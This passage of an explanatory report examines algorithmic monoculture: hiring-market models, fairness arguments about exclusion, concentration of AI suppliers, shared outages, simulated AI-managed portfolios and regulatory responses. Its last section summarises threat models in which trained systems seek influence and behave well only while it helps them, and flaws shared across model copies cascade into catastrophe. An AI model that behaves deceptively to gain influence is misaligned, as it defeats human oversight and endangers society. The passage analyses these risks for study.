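The shared screen is the better choice in both columns, but each firm gets 2.425 when both choose it and would get 2.44 if both kept their own. The loss is under 1%, and it occurs only if the shared screen's error rate is between 4% and about 5.9%. If the error rate is below that range, sharing is better for everyone, and if it is above, a firm whose rival uses the shared screen would rather keep its own.

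When errors reverse the whole ranking, the example does not meet the first condition. If one ranking is correct and the other is reversed, the first candidate is worth 1 more than the second on the correct ranking but 2 less on the reversed one. So the firm hiring second would rather use the same ranking as its rival.

No one knows how often real rankings meet the conditions. They always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Kleinberg and Raghavan advise caution about this result because the model ignores how much the candidates differ in value. The conditions also hold for three candidates whose scores contain normally distributed errors. With 15 candidates and a different error distribution, the researchers found a case where firms prefer to share. Sharing makes no difference in the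 Plackett–Luce model, another standard model, which builds a ranking by drawing candidates one at a time, with better odds for better candidates. Taking the highest-ranked remaining candidate on the rival's list is therefore equivalent to making a new draw from those who are left.

The losses in the numerical examples are small. The loss is about 4% in an example with three candidates, and in another with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Losses this small would be hard to notice, since no breakdown would draw attention to them.

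### A limit on the loss

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved a limit on the loss in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. (Kleinberg here is Robert, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper.) When firms choose their rankings freely and none can gain by switching, the people they hire are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible choice of rankings. This holds for any number of firms and any mix of private and shared rankings.

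The proof compares the free-choice outcome with the best arrangement. When a firm's turn comes under free choice, the person it would hire in the best arrangement either has already been hired by an earlier firm or is still available. The value of the people already hired counts toward the free-choice total, so that total is at least their combined value. If the person is still available, the firm could switch to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement and expect to do at least as well as by hiring them. Since no firm gains by switching, the free-choice total is also at least the combined value of the people still available. These two combined values add up to the best possible total, so the free-choice total is at least half of it.

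No lower limit is possible, but the worst case has little to do with sharing itself. In the worst case, only two candidates are worth anything. One shared ranking always puts the best candidate first and everyone else in random order, while another reliably lists both valuable candidates near the top. If every firm uses the first ranking, none gains by switching, and together they almost certainly miss the other valuable candidate. The best outcome is also a monoculture, with every firm using the second ranking.

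The limit holds only if no candidate has a negative value, whereas Kleinberg and Raghavan allow for employees who produce less than they cost. The rankings must also be *stochastically consistent*, meaning that for any two candidates, with the order of everyone else fixed, a ranking is at least as likely to put the better one in the higher place as in the lower one.

Common models of random error meet this condition, but a systematic fault may not. The screens in the three-candidate example violate it because whenever they put B first, they put C above A. A hiring tool that consistently marks down strong applicants with slow internet connections would violate it too. If the wrong order can be up to 25% more likely than the right one, the guarantee drops from 50% to about 39% of the best possible total. With no restriction on the rankings, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.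 The guarantee is therefore least secure when a shared component makes consistent errors.

### Markets with many firms

Applicants also choose among firms, which Kleinberg and Raghavan's model leaves out. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, model a market with many firms, more applicants than jobs, and applicants who each prefer some firms to others. A firm sees an applicant's true value $v$ plus a random error. Under monoculture, all firms see the same score, $v + X$. Under polyculture, each firm $f$ sees its own score, $v + X_f$, with independent errors. Firms make offers to everyone above a cutoff, which turns out to be the same for all of them, and applicants take the offer they like best. An applicant gets a job if

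$$v + X > P_{\text{mono}} \quad \text{or} \quad v + \max_f X_f > P_{\text{poly}}$$

under monoculture and polyculture respectively, where $P$ is the cutoff.

Under polyculture, only an applicant's best score matters. Suppose that half the applicants can get jobs, that their true values are spread evenly on both sides of 65, and that each score is up to 20 points too high or too low, with every error equally likely. With 100 firms, an applicant worth 70 will almost certainly get at least one score near 90, while an applicant worth 60 can't get more than 80. The cutoff is near 85, which separates the two almost perfectly. Under monoculture, each applicant has just one score and the cutoff is 65, so the applicant worth 70 has a 63% chance of a job and the one worth 60 has a 38% chance.

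Peng and Garg prove that, if extreme errors are rare enough, firms using different algorithms (polyculture) come to hire only the best applicants as the number of firms grows, however inaccurate each firm is. Firms sharing one algorithm (monoculture) keep making the same proportion of mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan note that Peng and Garg later showed that when errors are often extreme, polyculture approaches a lottery, because an applicant's best score mostly reflects one freak error.

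Applicants may still prefer monoculture. An applicant above the shared cutoff gets an offer from every firm, so everyone who is hired gets their first choice. Under polyculture, an applicant's only offer may come from a firm far down their list. The applicant worth 70 has to weigh a near-certain job somewhere under polyculture against a 63% chance of their first choice under monoculture. The applicant worth 60 has a chance of a job only under monoculture.

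As in the earlier résumé simulation, applying widely helps less when firms share a score. In Peng and Garg's model, it doesn't raise anyone's chance of a job at all under monoculture, while polyculture favors people who can afford many applications. They cite figures from the Common App, which many American colleges use for admissions, showing that applicants who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school. Polyculture also hurts employers and colleges, because a mediocre applicant who applies everywhere can look as good as a strong one who applies to a few places.

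Hedden and Raghavan object that both models assume independent errors under polyculture. Human recruiters share biases, for example in favor of attractive candidates, and algorithms often learn from overlapping data. Rival companies' language models also make correlated errors, as described earlier, which supports this objection. Polyculture's advantage is probably much smaller in a real market than in the models.

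### The argument from exclusion

Another objection to monoculture concerns the people a shared algorithm rejects. Creel and Hellman (2022) give the fullest version in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*.

1. A single arbitrary rejection does not wrong the applicant. An employer that uses a poor screening tool harms its own interests, and it has no duty to applicants to pursue those interests efficiently. (Racial discrimination and broken promises are wrong for other reasons.)
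2. When many employers use one algorithm, or algorithms trained on the same data, they reject the same people. If the few Williams College graduates in the training data happened to be bad employees, for example, all these employers may reject everyone from Williams.
3. Exclusion from most jobs or loans seriously limits a person's life, so it needs a justification.
4. An arbitrary rule has no justification. Even an accurate rule may not have a sufficient one, because its only merit may be that it serves the company.
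5. The exclusion is often avoidable, because an equally accurate algorithm would make its mistakes about other people.

Creel and Hellman conclude that excluding someone from a whole sector can be wrong even if no single rejection is. In one example, two algorithms each find nine of the ten best applicants, but one misses Alice and the other misses Juan. If every employer uses the algorithm that misses Alice, she has no chance anywhere, and no employer gains from that. They propose adding some randomness to the choice of algorithm.

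Bommasani and colleagues add that when employers judge applicants separately, applicants are not bound to be rejected everywhere, because employers' needs and biases differ. They base their account of the harm on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that people in a just society relate to each other as equals. But they concede that some people must go without a job if candidates outnumber positions.

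### Does monoculture leave more people without jobs?

Hedden and Raghavan build their reply on that concession. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job however the candidates are ranked. In a smaller example, two firms hire in turn from three candidates, and every ranking is equally likely. Candidate C's chance of going without a job is one third under both monoculture and polyculture. Under monoculture, C is last in two of the six possible rankings. Under polyculture, C goes without a job if the first firm ranks someone else first (four of its six rankings) and the second firm ranks C below the other remaining candidate (three of six), which happens in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings.

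This refutes the claim that monoculture must put more people out of work, but it doesn't fully answer Creel and Hellman, who also care whether the exclusion is justified. In the example with candidates worth 3, 2 and 0, one person always goes without a job. The best candidate, A, is left out 10% of the time with the shared screen and 4% of the time with the less accurate private ones. If errors reverse the whole ranking, A's risk is 10% with a shared screen and 1% with private ones, but the private screens raise B's risk from zero to 18% and make the firms' decisions worse overall. The number of people without jobs is the same in all these cases, so we can't tell from it who has a legitimate complaint.

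Creel later argued that an applicant whose résumé no human reads has had no chance at the job. Hedden and Raghavan compare this to saying a team that missed the playoffs never had a chance at the championship. They accept that an interview can give someone practice or confidence, but think it matters little if no job follows.

Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether monoculture is more likely to shut out a whole social group. With 90 jobs for 100 candidates, one algorithm excludes all ten members of a group if it ranks them in the last ten places. Ninety different algorithms seem far less likely to all rank the group last, but they can exclude it without doing so. A candidate whom every firm ranks second can still go without a job if each firm has a different favorite. If every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, monoculture is sure to exclude a group. If no algorithm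 is that biased, monoculture won't exclude any group, but polyculture still could by accident. They conclude that neither system is clearly worse.

Another worry is that monoculture might leave the same people out of work year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a good algorithm accounts for new qualifications and recent work, so its rankings will change. Polyculture can also exclude the same person repeatedly. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, B is again without a job.

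That reply is weaker when the shared algorithm reacts to a lasting characteristic. Hedden and Raghavan mention Kyle Behm, whose case Cathy O'Neil described in a 2016 book. One employer after another rejected him, and he eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. New qualifications might not have helped him much. Sharing the algorithm presumably didn't change the number of jobs, but that doesn't make his exclusion any fairer.

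### Credit, moderation and medicine

The reply about numbers works only if rejecting one person creates an opening for another. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, monoculture would leave more people out. They set this case aside for hiring because it would mean more jobs under polyculture. They also mention a small exception, in which firms all pursue the same few candidates and fail to fill their positions.

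Creel and Hellman and their critics all treat lending much like hiring. According to Hedden and Raghavan, creditors have roughly a fixed amount to lend, so monoculture shouldn't exclude more people from credit. A fixed amount is doubtful, at least in the short run, because a bank that turns down a good borrower can buy government bonds instead of lending to someone else. When Equifax's faulty code lowered people's credit scores in 2022, nothing required lenders to lower their cutoffs to match.

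If lenders keep their cutoffs fixed, sharing a score increases the number of good borrowers whom every lender rejects, as in the earlier example of five systems. Lenders that notice they are making too few loans may eventually relax their cutoffs, so the effect in credit is probably somewhere between that example and the hiring model.

Comment moderation is a clearer exception. A website that removes a harmless comment doesn't publish a different one in its place, so a shared toxicity score can increase the number of people who can't post anywhere. Similarly, if two hospitals use the same diagnostic tool and it misses a tumor, a second opinion at the other hospital may miss it too, and no other patient benefits from the mistake. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

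Their example of the exception is film awards. The same actor could win at every awards show, so a shared ranking would leave more actors without a prize. They expect competition to limit this, because viewers would have little reason to watch the later shows. This pressure is much weaker in lending, where a bank doesn't lose customers just because it approves the same people as its rivals.

### Combining many judgments into one algorithm

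Peng and Garg's result favors polyculture because firms using different algorithms have many independent scores between them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that one shared algorithm could use all those scores too. If it gave each applicant the highest score from any of the separate algorithms, it would also come to select only the best applicants as the number of algorithms grew. Averaging the scores can be even more accurate, for example when the errors are normally distributed.

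They tested this in simulations with 1,000 candidates, where the typical error in a score was half the typical difference between a candidate and the average. In one version the firms hired in turn, and in another they each had ten jobs and candidates chose among their offers. The combined algorithm hired the best people in every case. Polyculture did almost as well, and a monoculture with one ordinary score did somewhat worse. The combined algorithm uses all the firms' scores in every decision, while each firm in a polyculture uses only its own.

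The comparison shows that the number of independent judgments matters more than whether firms share the final ranking, but a real vendor might not gather those judgments. One employer may give a personality test while another looks at social media, and a vendor may not find it worthwhile to do both. If the separate judgments come from hiring managers, the vendor would have to ask all of them about every candidate, which would defeat much of the purpose of using an algorithm.

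Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to help here too, since a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. The limit that Kleinberg and colleagues proved supports this expectation as long as firms are free to seek other information. In practice, a small firm that can't afford its own assessment doesn't have that option.

### Too little exploration

Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture may be that decision-makers learn too little under it, a point critics have hardly developed. Suppose the first few recruiters who see a candidate's profile happen to scroll past it. The hiring platform treats this as a sign of low quality and stops showing the profile, so it collects no more data that could show whether that assessment was wrong. A recruiter who finds people at career fairs might still meet that candidate.

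The paper studies this with a *bandit problem*, a standard model of choosing between options whose payoffs people learn only by trying them. People take turns choosing between two options, and each person picks the one with the better average result so far. If the better option has a run of bad luck early on, everyone may abandon it for good. Under monoculture, everyone sees all earlier results. Under polyculture, people are split into groups and see only their own group's results, plus some initial data shared by everyone.

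Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough time, an observer who sees all the results is more likely to identify the better option under polyculture. If each group has probability $w$ of settling on the worse option, given the initial data, then $k$ separate groups all settle on it with probability $w^k$. For $w = 20\%$ and three groups, that probability is 0.8%. If at least one group settles on each option, the observer eventually has plenty of data on both.

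The benefit depends on somebody combining the groups' results. Each separate group is as likely to settle on the worse option as one large group would be, so on average just as many people choose it in the long run. Polyculture produces the information needed to correct the mistake, but the people in this model never receive it.

Hiring also forces some exploration, because two firms can't hire the same person, so one must try someone else. To test whether this is enough, Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates. Polyculture still led to better hires than an ordinary monoculture, and an outside observer would misjudge fewer candidates at the end. A monoculture that started with all the firms' information combined made better hires than polyculture, and the observer would misjudge about as many candidates. The simulation assumes that every firm learns how well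 its rivals' employees perform, which real firms rarely do.

An algorithm can also explore on purpose by giving a bonus to options that little is known about. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study of hiring data from a Fortune 500 company in which such an algorithm selected a more diverse group of candidates than algorithms that simply ranked people by estimated quality. Users may not want exploration, since a car buyer is unlikely to want a car that is probably second-best so that later buyers can learn from it, but Google, Netflix and LinkedIn all show some results that they expect to be less good, and this hasn't driven their users away. Users with unusual tastes, or who ignore the recommendations, also add some exploration. How much a shared algorithm loses by learning too little therefore depends on how its supplier runs it and how closely people follow it, and neither can be determined for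 a real market from the simulations.

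## How concentrated are the shared components, and could one failure hit many firms at once?

The importance of a shared component depends on how many firms rely on it and what they can do without it. It can cause many firms to fail together in two ways. Its supplier can suffer an outage or withdraw the service, which cuts off every firm that uses it. Or the component can keep working but lead firms to similar judgments, so that they all sell the same stocks or turn down the same borrowers. Market shares help measure the first risk but seem to be a poor guide to the second.

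### Market shares

The usual measure of concentration is the *Herfindahl–Hirschman index*, the sum of the squared market shares. If supplier $m$ has a share $s_m$ of the market, the index is

$$H = \sum_m s_m^2$$

It is 1 for a monopoly and 0.2 for five suppliers of equal size. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, uses figures from the web statistics company StatCounter, which put the five leading AI chatbots at 80.5%, 10.9%, 5.9%, 1.8% and 1.0% of worldwide use in September 2026. The index is then

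$$0.805^2 + 0.109^2 + 0.059^2 + 0.018^2 + 0.010^2 \approx 0.66$$

Nearly all of this comes from the leader. The market is about as concentrated as one with 1/0.66, or 1.5, equal suppliers.

Suppose each supplier is down with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The average share of users without service is then $p$, however concentrated the market is. But the variance of that share is $p(1-p)H$, where $H$ is the index, so concentration makes outages hit more people at once without making them more common for any one person. If $p$ is 1%, more than half of all chatbot users are without service at once 1% of the time, because the leader serves more than half of them. With five equal suppliers, at least three would have to fail together, which would happen about 0.001% of the time.

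Real suppliers are not all equally likely to fail, and their failures may not be independent. The second problem is more serious, because an index of the companies that sell a product leaves out the companies they buy from. Suppose five vendors of hiring software each have 20% of the market, which gives an index of 0.2. If three of them build on one foundation model and two on another, the index for models is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. If both models run in the same cloud company's data centers, the index for clouds is 1. Kohli similarly argues that the 0.66 is probably too low as a measure of dependence on models, because several chatbots run on the same ones.

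### Finding the suppliers' suppliers

A dependency map shows datasets, models and products as points, with an arrow from each one to whatever depends on it. Following the arrows from a dataset leads to every product that depends on it, however many companies are in between.

For open models, much of the information is already public. A developer who publishes a model on Hugging Face can name the model it came from and note whether the new one is a fine-tuned version, a compressed copy or a merger of several models. Researchers can combine these entries into family trees. A large family shows that developers often build on a particular base model, but not how many people use the resulting models, many of which may be experiments that nobody runs. A shared ancestor also doesn't guarantee shared failures, as the experiments on adapted models showed.

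These maps contain only disclosed links. Text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, the two commercial models with nearly identical wrong answers, would have appeared separate on a map drawn from public statements. Companies disclose even less about their training data.

Financial regulators can require firms to disclose their suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. For critical functions, the register must also list important subcontractors. Supervisors collect the registers and can see which companies many firms depend on.

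The European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) held 13 workshops with banks and found that most of the banks in the sample built their own models for credit and fraud decisions but ran them on cloud companies' servers. A register of contracts would show when banks share a cloud company, but not whether two banks had trained their models on the same credit bureau's data, which could lead both to misjudge the same borrowers. For the banks in the sample, a cloud outage is probably a more immediate common risk than an identical credit model.

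### When a common supplier stops

On 18 November 2025, many people could not reach ChatGPT, Claude or X. The three services belong to competing companies, but all used Cloudflare, which passes traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. According to Cloudflare, a change to a database had put duplicate entries into a file used by its bot-detection model, which doubled the file's size. Cloudflare's systems sent the file to machines across its network, where the software that handles traffic could not load it and crashed. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

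One faulty file caused an outage for some Cloudflare customers. Sites on an older version of Cloudflare's software stayed up, but the file silently set every visitor's bot score to zero, so sites that blocked suspected bots also turned away people. Someone who kept a Claude subscription as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost access to both in the outage, even though neither company's model had failed.

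According to official figures in Solutions Magazine's *Of the 3,383 incidents recorded in 2025, cybersecurity accounted for only 10%*, nearly a third of the major technology incidents that financial firms reported under DORA came from a failure at a third party, and a third had effects across borders. Joshua Walker (2026) reported in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* that EU regulators called technology risk highly interconnected. But the figures cover all kinds of technology, and the third parties include other financial firms and infrastructure operators, so the figures don't show how many incidents involved AI.

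About one in five cyber incidents in euro area banks began at a third party, according to ECB findings reported in EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). These banks outsource much of their technology to a few large companies outside the EU. No cyber incident has yet become systemic in the euro area banking system. The ECB says large suppliers may be better at defending themselves and their clients, partly because they may have early access to the most advanced AI models. A bank that moves to a large supplier may therefore have fewer incidents, but those it does have may affect more banks.

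A supplier can also shut down a service permanently, as Jigsaw is doing with Perspective, which scores text for toxicity. Customers then have time to prepare, but they all have to find a replacement during the same period.

### When firms act alike

Some of the best-known joint failures in finance involved no outage. In October 1987, investors had $60–90 billion of shares under "portfolio insurance", which used formulas to sell shares as prices fell. In August 2007, quantitative funds with similar holdings all sold at about the same time. Kohli cites both cases as precedents for AI-managed portfolios.

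Acting alike is dangerous in a market because each firm's sales lower the price for all the others. Suppose a fall in prices triggers sales that push prices down by a further fraction $\kappa$ of the fall. The second fall triggers a third, and so on, so a first fall of $\Delta p_0$ grows to

$$\Delta p_0\,(1 + \kappa + \kappa^2 + \dots) = \frac{\Delta p_0}{1-\kappa}$$

as long as $\kappa$ is below 1. The first fall doubles if $\kappa$ is 0.5 and grows fivefold if it is 0.8. Lenders that share a wrong credit score have no such loop, at least in the short run, because one bank's refusal does not lower the applicant's score at the next.

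Buying from different suppliers doesn't necessarily prevent firms from failing together. *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) gives the example of two funds whose teams built different kinds of model. If both models learn from similar prices and company filings and pursue similar goals, they may buy the same shares after good news and sell them after losses, and the market reacts to those trades regardless of which software produced them.

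The trades on a given day can also come from fewer models than are in use. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) points out that prices reflect only the firms that choose to trade, and that a news story's presentation may affect which models lead firms to do so. Suppose ten funds use one model and ten use another. If a story's wording leads only the funds using the first model to trade, every order comes from a single model, although a concentration index based on installed models would still be 0.5.

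### A simulated market of AI-managed portfolios

Kohli simulated a market in which AI agents manage money for many clients. Each agent runs on a model from one of a few suppliers and invests in 20 large US stocks and cash. Its view of the stocks combines a part common to all models, a part specific to its supplier and a part specific to the client. Each agent also extrapolates recent returns to some extent.

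Automatic risk rules then check each portfolio every day. Half the agents cut their stock holdings when volatility rises above a target, and 30% halve them once the client's portfolio has lost more than 15%. The agents' trades move prices, which can set off more of these rules.

For a large number of clients, the average correlation between two agents' views is

$$\bar r = (1-h)\,[\rho + (1-\rho)H]$$

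Here $h$ is the share of the variation in views that is specific to the client, $\rho$ is the share of the rest that is common to all models, and $H$ is the concentration index. Kohli sets $h$ to 0.4 and takes a $\rho$ of 0.48 from an earlier simulation with language models. With the StatCounter index of 0.66, the correlation is 0.49, so millions of clients have the equivalent of about two independent views. Spreading the clients evenly over an unlimited number of suppliers would raise that number to only 3.5, because the part common to all models would remain.

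These similar views did not cause market-wide selling. Kohli found that, in the worst 1% of cases, the agents pushed the whole market down over five days by 0.62% when they managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Replacing the five unequal suppliers with ten equal ones made no measurable difference.

This is because the agents' views mostly concern which stocks to hold. If every agent comes to prefer one stock to another, they all buy the first and sell the second, and the market as a whole barely moves. A market-wide fall requires the agents to cut their stock holdings together, and the risk rules make them do this whichever supplier they use. Kohli also gave the same views to a traditional automated adviser that reviewed each client once a month on staggered dates. The AI agents' worst falls were about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large.

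Shared views sometimes even softened the falls. When agents acted strongly on their views, the worst falls were 2.05% with fully independent views and 1.44% with a single supplier. Kohli attributes this to the way trades move prices in the model, roughly in proportion to the square root of the imbalance between buying and selling. Suppose agents sell 1 unit each of two stocks that nobody else is trading. Both prices fall by $\sqrt{1} = 1$. Now suppose a shared view has already produced 3 units of net buying in the first stock and 3 units of net selling in the second. The same sales change the two imbalances to 2 and −4, and the average price effect goes from 0 to

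$$\frac{\sqrt{2} - \sqrt{4}}{2} \approx -0.29$$

The market falls by 0.29 instead of 1. If prices moved in proportion to the imbalance, the fall would be 1 in both cases. Kohli reran the simulation with proportional price effects, and the softening seemed to shrink, but the two estimates are too imprecise to confirm the explanation.

Kohli also concludes that concentration causes crowding, in which many clients buy or sell the same stocks at once, but the evidence for this is weaker. When agents acted more strongly on their views, extreme movements of single stocks relative to the market grew from 3.27% to 4.45%. Switching to ten equal suppliers reduced these movements by only about 5% when agents acted strongly and about 1% when they acted cautiously, and the 1% reduction was indistinguishable from zero. Making views more specific to each client reduced them by 15% and 10% respectively.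 Crowding in the simulation therefore seems to come mainly from views that all the models share, with the number of suppliers having only a small effect.

### False information in the simulated market

Concentration mattered far more when one supplier's model went wrong. Kohli made agents too pessimistic for five days, as a false news story or corrupted data feed might, and compared each run with an otherwise identical run without the error.

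| Agents that received the false signal | Largest fall caused |
|---|---|
| All, with the StatCounter shares | 1.22% |
| All, with ten equal suppliers | 1.28% |
| Those of one supplier with 80% of agents | 1.05% |
| Those of one supplier with 40% of agents | 0.67% |
| Those of one supplier with 10% of agents | 0.19% |

An error at the dominant supplier did more than five times as much damage as the same error at one of ten equal suppliers. But having ten suppliers gave no protection if the false story reached every model. This matches the earlier finding that a false web page can mislead rival chatbots whose developers share nothing else.

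A market with ten suppliers also has more companies that could make such an error than a market with one or two. If every supplier in either market is equally likely to make one, errors will be more frequent in the market with ten. The total harm over many years could be as large, although each error would do less damage.

The misinformation test also shows how much the main result depends on the assumption, used in ordinary runs, that the agents' views are mostly about one stock compared with another. If real models tended to produce negative views of the whole market at the same time, concentration could contribute to market-wide selling, much as it did when the dominant supplier's model went wrong.

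### What the simulation implies for supervisors

If market-wide selling comes mainly from risk rules, a supervisor who watches only the concentration index will miss it. Kohli tested this on 240 simulated economies with randomly chosen features, using data from the first half of each run to predict the worst falls in the second half. In the economies held back for testing, the concentration index had no predictive value. The agents' share of the market explained 23% of the variation in the falls, and a measure based on market volatility, the size of the agents' combined trades and the effect of trades on prices explained 56%.

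Measuring ordinary volatility wouldn't reveal the danger either. The market's yearly volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of it, because their effect was concentrated in rare, fast falls. Kohli also replayed real price histories with agents managing 10% of the market. The 20 stocks lost 39.7% in the 2020 crash, and the agents added another 8.6 percentage points to that loss. They did not deepen the final low of the 2008 crisis, because they sold early and bought back before prices reached bottom.

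These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The simulated agents follow formulas and are not language models, and no one has data on real AI-managed trading at this scale. The model also leaves out other investors, who could make the falls smaller by buying when the agents sell, or larger by selling ahead of them. Sharing retrieval sources could make real models more alike than the simulation assumes. The most useful result is qualitative. Firms can use many suppliers and still sell at the same time if their risk rules react to the same signal, so the diversity of suppliers and of rules has to be checked separately.

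### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

Experiments with language models give some reason for optimism. In 2025, US Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated classic laboratory studies of herding with language models in place of people. In these studies, participants trade an asset one after another, and each gets a private hint about its value and can see how others have traded. The models relied mostly on their own hints and followed the crowd less than people had. But when the researchers told them to maximize profit, the models could be led to herd in situations where herding was profitable.

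In those experiments, each trader gets a private hint, and herding means ignoring that hint to copy other traders. In a real market, many models read the same news, so they can make the same trade without herding in this sense. The result therefore doesn't contradict the concern about shared models, though it does suggest that AI could reduce bubbles that grow because people imitate each other.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* tested the effect of misleading shared information in a simulated market where all the trading agents read commentary from the same changing pool. With neutral commentary, all three models tested always traded in the direction that moved the price toward the asset's underlying value, which stabilizes a market. When the commentary discredited the information about that value, the models traded against that information, and the resulting market was worse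 than one made up entirely of uninformed traders trading at random. Adding more agents could not help, because they all made the same error.

The risk also depends on the type of AI. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward. The Q-learning agents coordinated closely but were prone to something like a bank run, in which people withdraw their money because they expect others to. The language models were less prone to runs, but their behavior varied more and was harder to predict. This comparison between two kinds of AI does not show whether language models would cause fewer runs than human depositors.

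### Official assessments

Regulators have warned about both routes to joint failure for several years. In a November 2024 assessment, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, stressed concentration among model suppliers and the danger that AI would make firms behave more alike in markets. The Bank for International Settlements later summarized the assessment in *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2025).

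In *The rise of artificial intelligence*, the ECB's Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) warned that operational risks and "too-big-to-fail" problems might grow if financial firms used AI widely and its suppliers were concentrated. The first condition is now close to being met for generative AI. Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use it, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). But ECB President Christine Lagarde said in the same report that most current uses involve limited autonomy, so a person usually still has to review an answer before it leads to a trade or a loan decision.

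The ECB returned to the subject on 18 November 2026 with Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), which draws on surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and recent research. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the ECB paper concludes that the same technology can expose firms to a shared risk even when they use it for different tasks. For example, if a bank used a supplier's model to detect fraud and an asset manager used it for research, a failure at the supplier would affect both.

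The study also describes how a bank that does not use AI can still lose money if AI disrupts the companies it has lent to. By the study's own measure, many companies stand to gain or lose from AI, most of them in information technology and finance. A bank's register of its own suppliers would not include this indirect exposure.

The ECB study calls for better data on the use of AI, which supervisors seem to lack. Scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system as a whole, ranked the features of AI that could worsen systemic risk, putting the difficulty of monitoring AI first and concentration among suppliers second (ESRB, 2025). That order makes sense, because supervisors can't limit a shared dependence that nobody has found.

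The Bank of England has voiced similar concerns. In a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden argued that central banks must adapt quickly and cooperate internationally so that the next technological surprise does not test financial stability. According to Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience*, minutes of the Bank's AI Consortium also record a discussion of how supplier concentration affects markets.

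A report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, announced in the university's *AI Resilience* (2026), describes how AI systems that look independent can share weaknesses, so that failures could spread across businesses and industries. This matters to insurers because a shared failure can produce many claims at once. An insurer covering 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of an AI failure in a given year, can expect about 10 claims a year if the failures are independent, and will rarely get more than 20. If all the firms depend on one component that fails with the same probability, the insurer will get 1,000 claims in one year out of 100, on average, and none in the others. Insurers therefore have good reason to study shared failures carefully, but they also gain when customers worry about risks they sell protection against.

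### What supervisors can require of critical suppliers

Supervisors have traditionally dealt with technology suppliers through the banks that use them, and the ECB still largely does. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* reports that the ECB asked banks for action plans by 31 October 2026, and that banks should identify the outside software they rely on and get assurances from their suppliers. A bank may have little power to make a large cloud company give such assurances.

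DORA also lets EU authorities oversee a supplier directly once they have designated it as critical to the financial sector. They can demand information and carry out inspections. If a supplier refuses to cooperate, they can impose a penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. Their recommendations, which can cover security and the use of subcontractors, are not binding, but a supplier has to explain why it rejects one. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service.

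In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers to the financial sector count as critical, and the financial regulators can then make binding rules for the services those suppliers provide to it. The rules require suppliers to report serious incidents, test how they would cope with disruption and manage risks in their own supply chains. Regulators can also give a supplier orders.

A company can be critical to the AI industry without falling under these rules. The first EU list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Supervisors could oversee, at least in part, the models that banks use through a listed cloud company, but they had no direct oversight of those two developers.

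Both regimes are mainly about keeping services running and secure. A supplier could meet every requirement on outages, backups and incident reports while its model gives a hundred asset managers the same bad advice. Supervisors would have to look for that shared error in the firms' trades and risk rules, few of which appear in a register of suppliers.

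## Could a flaw shared by many copies of one model cause a catastrophe?

Some AI safety researchers worry about a joint failure so large that society could not recover from it. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, called this a *correlated automation failure*. He expected it to start when society was already under strain, for example from a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a few automated systems fail in response to the shock. Their failures put other systems in situations unlike their training, so those systems fail too, while frightened people also make mistakes. Training has also produced some systems that seek influence and behave well only as long as this helps them. Christiano thought it very plausible that ordinary training would produce such systems, but did not know how often.

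This cascade doesn't require identical systems, but in 2020 the researcher Evan Hubinger gave reasons to expect nearly identical ones during AI *takeoff*, the period in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable. Training an advanced model costs much more than running it, so its developer can run many copies, and most organizations will pay to use it instead of training their own. Rivals that do train their own will copy a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers will also use each model to help build the next, so the next will tend to share its properties. Hubinger concluded that advanced AI systems would probably all be about equally safe or all be unsafe, so it would matter a great deal whether the first one was safe.

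Together, the two posts suggest this argument:

1. A few models do a large share of society's important work.
2. Copies of a model share its flaws.
3. Some flaws show only under rare conditions, so testing can miss them.
4. Those conditions can reach many copies at once.
5. People cannot take over the work in time to prevent lasting damage.

All five premises must be true of the same flaw and the same work. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 17%.

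### How much important work do a few models do?

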